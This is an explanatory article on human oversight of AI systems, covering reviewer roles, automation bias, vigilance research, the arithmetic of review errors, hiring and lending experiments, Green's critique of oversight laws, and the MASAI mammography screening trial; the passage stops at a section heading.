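# Human oversight roles for AI systems, from case reviewers to Chief AI Officers

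## What human oversight is and who can carry it out

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system in use and step in when it is likely to cause harm. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks use it to score loan applications and employers use it to rank candidates. Many of these organisations assign a person to oversee the system, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. The overseer's work varies widely. A radiologist may look at every scan the software has flagged, an engineer may look only at monthly error rates, and an executive may sign off the system's known faults without ever seeing an output. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these roles, so it is a poor guide to who should catch which problems.

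Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a more usable definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They treat oversight as deliberate. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd result does not count. Oversight is often shared across several people, ranks or even organisations. It consists of monitoring, which means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark such as a performance threshold or a legal standard, and intervening, which can mean correcting one output, halting a process, passing a case upward or retraining the system. Oversight works to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe, so neither a signed checklist nor a high number of overrides (a reviewer's decisions to depart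 from the AI output) proves that it is working.

Some goals of oversight are also harder for people to achieve than others. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Error detection is harder, because the person must notice a bad output while the system appears to be working normally. The hardest goal is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where person and system together outperform either alone. It requires people to leave good outputs unchanged as well as fix bad ones, so an organisation that staffs for handover should not expect it.

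### Three layers around one head scan

One of their worked examples is a hospital that uses AI on head CT scans. The software looks for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions, gives a probability and moves worrying scans up the radiologists' worklist. A missed bleed can delay a referral to neurosurgery, and a false alarm can lead to treatment the patient does not need.

Real-time oversight means checking individual outputs before they do harm. Here the reporting radiologist does this by comparing the software's flag with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and she can ignore or override the flag. She works under time pressure and sees one patient at a time. If the software does badly on images from one scanner, she may correct it five times in a month without learning that four colleagues did the same.

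In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers look for patterns across many cases every week or month, and after any incident. They study alert rates, clusters of overrides and changes that follow a software update. They can have the model retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it. They can still miss a clinically important error, because an average can hide it.

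Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators compare audit findings and adverse-event reports with the terms of a medical device's approval. They can order retraining, restrict deployment or withdraw certification, regardless of what local clinicians prefer.

One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the tool to reach a diagnosis also oversees it in real time. The layers also depend on each other, because the safety team can see a cluster of overrides only if somebody records them. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own documentation template for a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that neither would be clearly responsible.

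Some definitions of oversight are narrower. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer may also monitor system performance or make engineering decisions, but that those tasks are not oversight. This definition is clear, but AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, make it harder to defend. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Gaube and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished outputs. They say people have to supervise agents during execution, because some actions are irreversible and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Yet they concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that guardrails may have to be in place before deployment. If they are right, a definition that excludes engineering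 decisions may exclude the safeguards that still work in those cases.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person in an oversight role can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: an action that would avert it is available, the person knows about both the risk and the action, they can carry the action through, and they want to do so.

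Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. An operator with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does a reviewer whose objections the organisation ignores by default. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. A reviewer who has a few seconds to answer a warning and cannot see what triggered it lacks that knowledge, however senior they are. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and follow through, including staying attentive. A person watching a fleet of driverless vehicles lacks it when the work is so uneventful that any normal mind would drift. Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly. A hiring manager may be responsible both for preventing unfairness and for inviting only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

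Sterz and colleagues deliberately use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool. As a result, nobody can certify a reviewer against the list, and it is more useful for identifying ways oversight can fail.

Time is the easiest of these to get wrong. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops had only four groups of three, but any organisation can calculate the time available per case before it appoints a reviewer.

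### Why careful people miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when the output is wrong. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs well, so laziness is a poor explanation for the bias. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become "learned carelessness". The temptation to check less therefore grows with the system's reliability. An output can also affect how a person interprets the evidence. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that agree with it. One remedy is to show reviewers the output only after they have reached their own view, but this takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

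Attention fades during long monitoring tasks, with or without AI. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His experiments showed a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Psychologists still dispute whether watchers lose the ability to tell a signal from noise, grow more reluctant to report one, or stop looking. Mackworth's practical findings are clearer. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an instruction to "remain vigilant" is a weak safeguard.

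Faults in a good system are also rare, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes, people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, though their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional training does not prevent the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* counts trained radiologists and airport screeners among those affected. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are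 primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the effect to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. If they are right, the effect is linked to the difficulty of monitoring for long periods.

Feedback kept Mackworth's watchers alert, but in Caruso and colleagues' data, feedback after every trial went with a larger shift in threshold, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Advice to give reviewers feedback is therefore unsafe unless it specifies how often and about what. The whole finding needs caution because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and because the participants were searching images. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that a person checking AI-written loan decisions would behave the same way.

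Even a reviewer who notices the fault may lack the practice or time to deal with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where designers automated what they could and left the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation failed. Operators rarely practise these tasks, and skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent months watching takes over as something close to a novice, when the process is going wrong and requires more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must take over in a hurry has no time for this.

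Bainbridge argued that if a computer is used because human judgement was not good enough, a person has no clear basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She called monitoring it an impossible task. Her objection holds where the reviewer has only the information the system had. The task is less hopeless where the reviewer has something the system lacks, such as a conversation with the patient or a sense that the case is unusual.

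### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers catch errors and they also make them, so whether review helps is partly a matter of counting. Let N be the number of decisions, e the share the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors left after review, or residual errors, are

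N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f].

The first term counts system errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts errors that the reviewer introduces. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and errs in 5% of them, there are 500 errors without review. A reviewer who catches 60% of these removes 300 and leaves 200. If she also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 190 errors, for a total of 390, which is fewer than without review. If she overturns 4%, she adds 380, and the total of 580 is higher than without review. The break-even point is f = ec/(1 − e), here about 3.2%.

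An organisation cannot tell from the override rate alone which case applies. In the good case, the reviewer overrides 490 outputs, which almost equals the number of errors the system made, but 190 of those outputs were right. An organisation also cannot easily raise c and lower f at the same time. A reviewer who demands more evidence before objecting will wrongly overturn fewer outputs but also catch fewer errors. Reviewers make this same shift when errors are rare.

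*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts to rate how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They only rated outputs and did not overturn decisions. But if an organisation treated each disagreement as an override, a system with a 5% error rate would go from 500 errors in 10,000 cases to 1,230, and review would reduce errors only once the system was wrong in nearly one case in five.

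Errors are seldom equally harmful, but counting them treats them as if they were. If each system error does ten times the harm of a wrongful reversal, as a missed bleed might compared with an unnecessary second look, the break-even value of f rises tenfold, to about 32%. Even a reviewer who often reverses correct outputs can then reduce total harm.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. If the first reviewer (c = 60%, f = 2%) is joined by an equally good and fully independent colleague, and either can overturn an output, they catch 84% of errors but wrongly overturn almost 4% of correct outputs, and total errors rise from 390 to about 456. If both must agree before an output changes, the total falls to about 324. Both figures assume that the reviewers err independently, which is optimistic. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that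 people who face the same low rate of positive cases in the same working conditions can come to share the same errors. Two reviewers who always made the same errors would produce the same results as one and cost twice as much.

### Doing, answering and checking

An organisation has to assign three jobs that are easy to confuse: doing the task, answering for it and checking it. In radiology, for example, the radiologist who writes the report does the task, with or without the software. The person who answers for it is the accountable owner, a named person who must explain the system's use and results. The owner may also have to record a risk acceptance, which is a decision to use the system despite its known remaining risks. One person can do more than one of these jobs, but anyone who checks their own work has a reason to find it satisfactory.

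It is a problem when overseers are held accountable without the means to act. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Naming someone on a form does not make them responsible in that sense. People in this position appear to sense what they lack. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than those who had one. Gaube and colleagues warn that such overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or employers. Accountability can also backfire when a reviewer does have power. If reviewers must justify in writing every override but not acceptances, some will let doubtful outputs stand.

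Many large organisations divide these jobs by the three lines model, which comes from corporate risk management and internal audit. The first line runs the activity and manages its risks day to day. The second line, which usually includes risk managers and compliance functions, sets limits and challenges the first. In banking, the demanding form of this work is called effective challenge. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the governing body rather than to the managers it audits. The lines sort people by their distance from the activity, so people in the same line can work in different layers of oversight, which are defined by what people look at. In the hospital, the radiologist at her screen and the department head who studies a month of overrides work in different layers, but both belong to the first line because both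 are responsible for getting scans read. A risk officer who can refuse the department's request to extend the software to children belongs to the second line, and the regulator is outside all three.

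## Experiments on recruiters, lenders and other reviewers of AI advice

Researchers can test whether reviewers remove more errors than they add by giving similar people the same cases with and without AI advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, did this with professionals in hiring and lending, where the EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report that these professionals did not reliably correct the AI's bias, or their own when a fair AI advised them.

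### Hiring and lending with fair and unfair advice

The researchers needed applicants whose real performance they knew. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. To simulate a job, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens (about €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and paid back 108 tokens.

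The researchers then trained two kinds of AI tool on these results. The "generic" tools used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They rated men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The "fair" tools left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources (HR) professionals each made twelve choices between two of these applicants. About half worked in Germany and half in Italy. 460 participants decided alone, 474 saw a fair tool's advice and 477 saw a generic tool's advice. Each participant earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with a tool saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of tool they had, and warned users of the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

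The two main outcomes were how well the chosen applicants had performed and how much gender and nationality affected the choice when other characteristics were equal. The table gives the average performance of the applicants the professionals chose and of those the AI recommended.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens repaid, bankers' choices | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Tokens repaid, AI's recommendations | – | 115 | 120 |
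| Sums solved, HR professionals' choices | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved, AI's recommendations | – | 61 | 65 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than random selection, and access to AI advice did not help them. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports as its main finding that people were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. People followed both tools little more often than chance, so this finding does not suggest automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues call the low rate algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice even when it would give better results.

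The advice still had some effect on who succeeded. Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, although the bankers on their own showed neither preference. The disadvantage for men disappeared with the fair AI, while Italians became less likely to succeed with the generic AI. The generic AI's effect on gender is less certain because the two publications differ. The conference paper reports that the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The detailed analysis in Gaudeul and colleagues' full report shows that the bias against men shrank overall and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals.

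Before the professionals started, the researchers asked them how much each characteristic mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. The AI's advice shifted the professionals' choices, but these stated preferences affected the choices about equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or none. Among German professionals, for example, the fair AI left the bias against Italians unchanged.

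People also did not seem to notice what kind of AI they had. Those with the generic AI rated its fairness as highly as the others rated the fair AI's, even though the researchers had told them the difference. How much people said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so an organisation cannot find out by asking its reviewers whether they defer too much.

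The experiment was artificial, which limits what it proves. A recruiter's experience helps little in guessing how many sums a stranger can do, and some participants complained that they had no CV or family circumstances to go on. The researchers also showed people a table of their own preferences first, which may have encouraged them to stick to those preferences. The researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the AI on, so its advantage may be smaller than reported. In hiring, the applicants recommended by the fair AI did no better than average, so people lost little by ignoring its recommendations. The results therefore apply best to reviewers in the situation Bainbridge thought hopeless, where they have the same few facts as the system and no special skill in interpreting them.

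### What reviewers thought their employers wanted

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. They generally saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One interviewee in finance asked whose perspective the AI should take, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

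Interviewees also wanted to know when they should override the AI. One described a workable rule from her own job, where staff could depart from a suggested credit risk if they had spoken to the customer and could justify a different view. Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that reviewers told to "use their judgement" will often apply their employer's priorities. Such reviewers may lack fitting intentions, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, and more training in how the software works would not help with that.

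Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should test the AI itself and also monitor the decisions people make with it. In their experiment, an auditor who tested only the fair tool would have found that it ignored nationality but missed the German professionals' continuing bias against Italians.

### Better than the person, or better than the best

The bankers with the generic AI did about as well as bankers without it and clearly worse than the AI would have done alone. These are separate comparisons, and people who argue about whether humans and AI work well together often mean different ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give each a name. If H is the performance of the human alone, A that of the AI alone and C that of the combination, then

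human augmentation means C > H, and

human–AI synergy means C > max(H, A).

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, compared the accuracy of people alone, AI alone and people using AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI reached 90%, better than either alone.

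Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see which pattern is typical. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation let them combine experiments that measured performance on different scales.

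Humans working with AI performed better on average than humans working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations performed worse on average than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation interested only in the measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to let the stronger of the two work alone.

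Results varied widely around this average, partly according to whether the human or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat both when the human alone was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice about it. If so, staff are least able to check AI on tasks where it outperforms them, which are the tasks organisations tend to buy it for.

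The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rests on only 34 results and the true figure could be zero.

The right comparison depends on the organisation. Where the law or ethics rules out letting the AI decide alone, the realistic alternative to a person with AI advice is a person without it, and the advice usually helps. Average accuracy also treats all errors as equally harmful, so a hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy if it has evidence that its reviewers catch the most harmful errors.

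### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older predictive systems, so they were weak evidence about tools that write text or hold a conversation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

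A cautious conclusion is that systems with much broader abilities have not eliminated the problem. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 does not establish a decline, because the estimates come from different experiments and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

The new evidence also has limits, despite covering 420 papers. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research does not show whether reviewers improve on the system. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than those now on sale. If newer models outperform the people who check them by a wider margin, the earlier pattern suggests larger losses, though this is only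 an extrapolation.

In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found higher synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests a better way of arranging the work. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers fixed this division in advance, and the gain there was not statistically significant. In both analyses, other features of the experiments could explain the difference. Still, the idea fits what the interviewees described. A loan officer may add nothing to a credit score by rechecking the income and age figures it already uses, but does add something by reporting on a conversation with the customer.

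### Explanations, training and first answers

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its outputs. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

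The record may be mixed because people rarely find out whether the advice was good. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with synergy in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, and with losses in studies that did not. This makes sense, because people struggle to judge persuasive explanations until they have seen some prove right and others wrong. But this compares different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

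However, in an opinion piece written for The Parliament Magazine before the EU adopted the AI Act, a researcher describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Outcome feedback may therefore help without being enough. It is also hard to provide in many jobs. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

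Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias, according to research that Green reviews, but the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. He is more hopeful about forcing people to slow down and give a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments. This method can help only if the preliminary answer is informative. The HR and banking professionals chose no better than chance on their own, so their preliminary answers would have given them nothing useful to compare with the AI's advice.

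### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, uses this kind of evidence to argue that governments have based their rules for human oversight on a mistake. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism does not apply to a safety team that studies a month of results.

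He argues that lawmakers assume people can do this job. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the decision, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that such oversight works, and that when they do cite research, they usually express doubts. Some guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which encourages reviewers to disagree even without good reason.

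Green's next premise is that people often cannot do what these policies require. London police officers, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from algorithmic advice, often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended for release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

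The Joint Research Centre's later experiment supports this premise, as does the finding that people make results worse when the AI is better than they are. The bird identification result and the other cases where the human did better than the AI do not support it. The evidence shows that lawmakers should not assume that reviewers are competent, but it does not support the stronger claim, which Green sometimes seems to make, that people cannot oversee algorithms at all.

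Green goes on to argue that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be good enough to do so, which a judge's discretion does not establish. He thinks the court should have examined the tool itself more closely. Cases like this show that an oversight rule can take the place of scrutiny, but not how often a government would have rejected a tool without such a rule.

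The last part of Green's argument concerns blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The technology companies and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation sloppy, though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who bought and sold such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who used it. This applies even if human oversight works, because a competent reviewer can still be blamed for a decision made far above them.

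### Justifying the tool before anyone uses it

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, rather than letting government algorithms decide alone or banning them all. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also need evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. In the second stage, it would publish this justification, and could start using the tool only after public review and approval.

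The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, which answers the complaint about blame. It would also have stopped an agency from adopting the lending tools in the Joint Research Centre's experiment by assuming that professionals would use them well, because the trial showed no improvement in the professionals' choices.

The main difficulty is that trials take time, and an agency would have to repeat them when it changed the software or the staff. Delay can also do harm if officials deciding alone do worse than the tool. The value of public approval depends on how well the public can question an agency's statistics. These are reasons to require more proof for a tool that affects people's liberty or their children than for one that sorts the post. The researcher in The Parliament Magazine suggested something similar for the EU. Checks on high-risk systems would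 include randomised trials of human oversight, and any system with biases that oversight cannot prevent would not be deployed in its current form.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The county says that supervisors have full discretion over the decision, whatever the score.

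For a time, the software displayed some scores incorrectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers departed from the recommendation more often when the displayed score was wrong. The study deserves more attention than the half sentence Green gives it as an exception to the general pattern, because the workers were doing their real jobs and nobody had told them which scores to distrust. They also had a reason to let a doubtful score stand, since the county's procedures called for a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

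The workers had information that the score lacked, such as who the caller said had hurt the child and how recently. The tool worked from administrative records about the people involved. The workers could also look up a family's history themselves, so a score that was far too low for a family with a long record might look odd to them. And they had to decide whether the report needed an investigation now, and a prediction about the next two years is only part of that decision. The HR and banking professionals had little such advantage, because the generic AI used all six characteristics they saw and the fair AI left out only gender and nationality.

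Results from one hotline do not show that reviewers in general catch errors. It is a good sign that workers there overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, but they may still have followed many of the wrong ones, and the comparison does not show whether children were safer as a result. The type of error also matters, because a software fault can produce a score that clashes with everything else a worker knows. If a model consistently overestimates the risk in poor families, its scores may look normal, especially to workers who also assume poor families are riskier. Staff who learned to screen calls before the tool arrived may also be better at questioning it than colleagues who have never worked without it.

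The case therefore counts against the broad claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it fits Green's proposal fairly well. He asks for evidence about a particular tool used by particular staff, which this case provides, but only because of an accident after the county had started using the tool. The county could have gathered such evidence beforehand by giving its workers a set of past calls with some of the scores deliberately changed. The effort would be small compared with the harm of a wrong decision about a child, although people may check more or less carefully when they know that no real family is involved.

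## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is easier to judge than the hotline workers' decisions, which the study could not show left children safer or not. A cancer that radiologists miss usually comes to light later and is recorded in a cancer registry. Swedish researchers relied on this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which compared AI-supported reading of mammograms (breast X-rays) with the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and did 44% less reading.

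European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the second reading takes a lot of their time for what it adds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which a second reading found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. They wanted to know whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

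### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four screening sites took part. A computer assigned each woman to one of two groups after the radiographer had taken her images. The radiologists knew which group she was in, but she and the radiographer did not.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The table shows the results for the roughly 40,000 women in the AI group at an interim safety check. It leaves out 306 examinations that the software failed to score, which went through standard reading.

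| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists saw the score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks. Radiologists made the final decision on recall and could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination and the software analysed none of them. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's conclusion, so their judgements were not independent.

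The radiologists were instructed to recall every woman whose score was in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, which could have made their review a formality. By the interim check, the software had flagged 490 examinations in this way, and the radiologists had recalled 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer. They departed from the default in the other 301 cases (61%), which is good evidence that they used their authority, though only later diagnoses could show whether they were right to clear those women.

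### More cancers found, and no more missed

At the interim check, radiologists had found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, which was almost the same size. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 46,345 readings for the AI group and 83,231 for the control group. Lång and colleagues did not time them, but at an assumed 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist would need 4.6 fewer months to do the AI group's readings.

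*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports similar results for all the women: 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29%.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. At the interim check, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and low-grade cancers of this kind may never do so. The later data are more reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes most of the extra cancers as small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

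The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is about one woman in 5,000 and could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the result narrowly met their criterion. It does not establish that AI lowers the interval cancer rate, which the ASCO Post claims in its headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

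Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It is calculated from the rates of caught and missed cancers, and 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5%, so any harmless cancers among the extra ones found with AI would have raised sensitivity without helping anyone.

### What could explain the result

The first likely reason is that the researchers divided the work so that people handled the cases where they were most likely to be useful. In the whole AI group, about one examination in 160 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 14 among those read by two radiologists. People tend to miss rare targets, and the software made cancers much less rare in the list that two radiologists read, as Lång and colleagues intended. They expected radiologists who knew the software's score to be quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk examinations and slower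 to raise false alarms in low-risk ones.

The same effect makes the single-reader list more dangerous, because a radiologist reading it finds only about one cancer in 1,000 examinations. The justification for this design is that few cancers end up on that list. In earlier studies, the same software version scored 87–90% of the cancers found at screening at 10, but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of interval cancers, which screening tends to miss, would therefore go to a single reader.

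These percentages also depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, against 87.1% for the older one, and made no difference for interval cancers. A clinic that installs the update but keeps the old rule is using a division of labour that MASAI did not test, even though the update looks like an improvement.

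The readers were also specialists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. They could look at a marked spot and judge it themselves, an advantage the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked.

Finally, the trial had systemic oversight, because the researchers could find out when the procedure was failing. Biopsies and surgery confirmed cancers among the women whom radiologists recalled, and the researchers used follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. They could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000, and the clinic watched the overall recall rate for a drop that might mean missed cancers.

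### What the trial cannot separate

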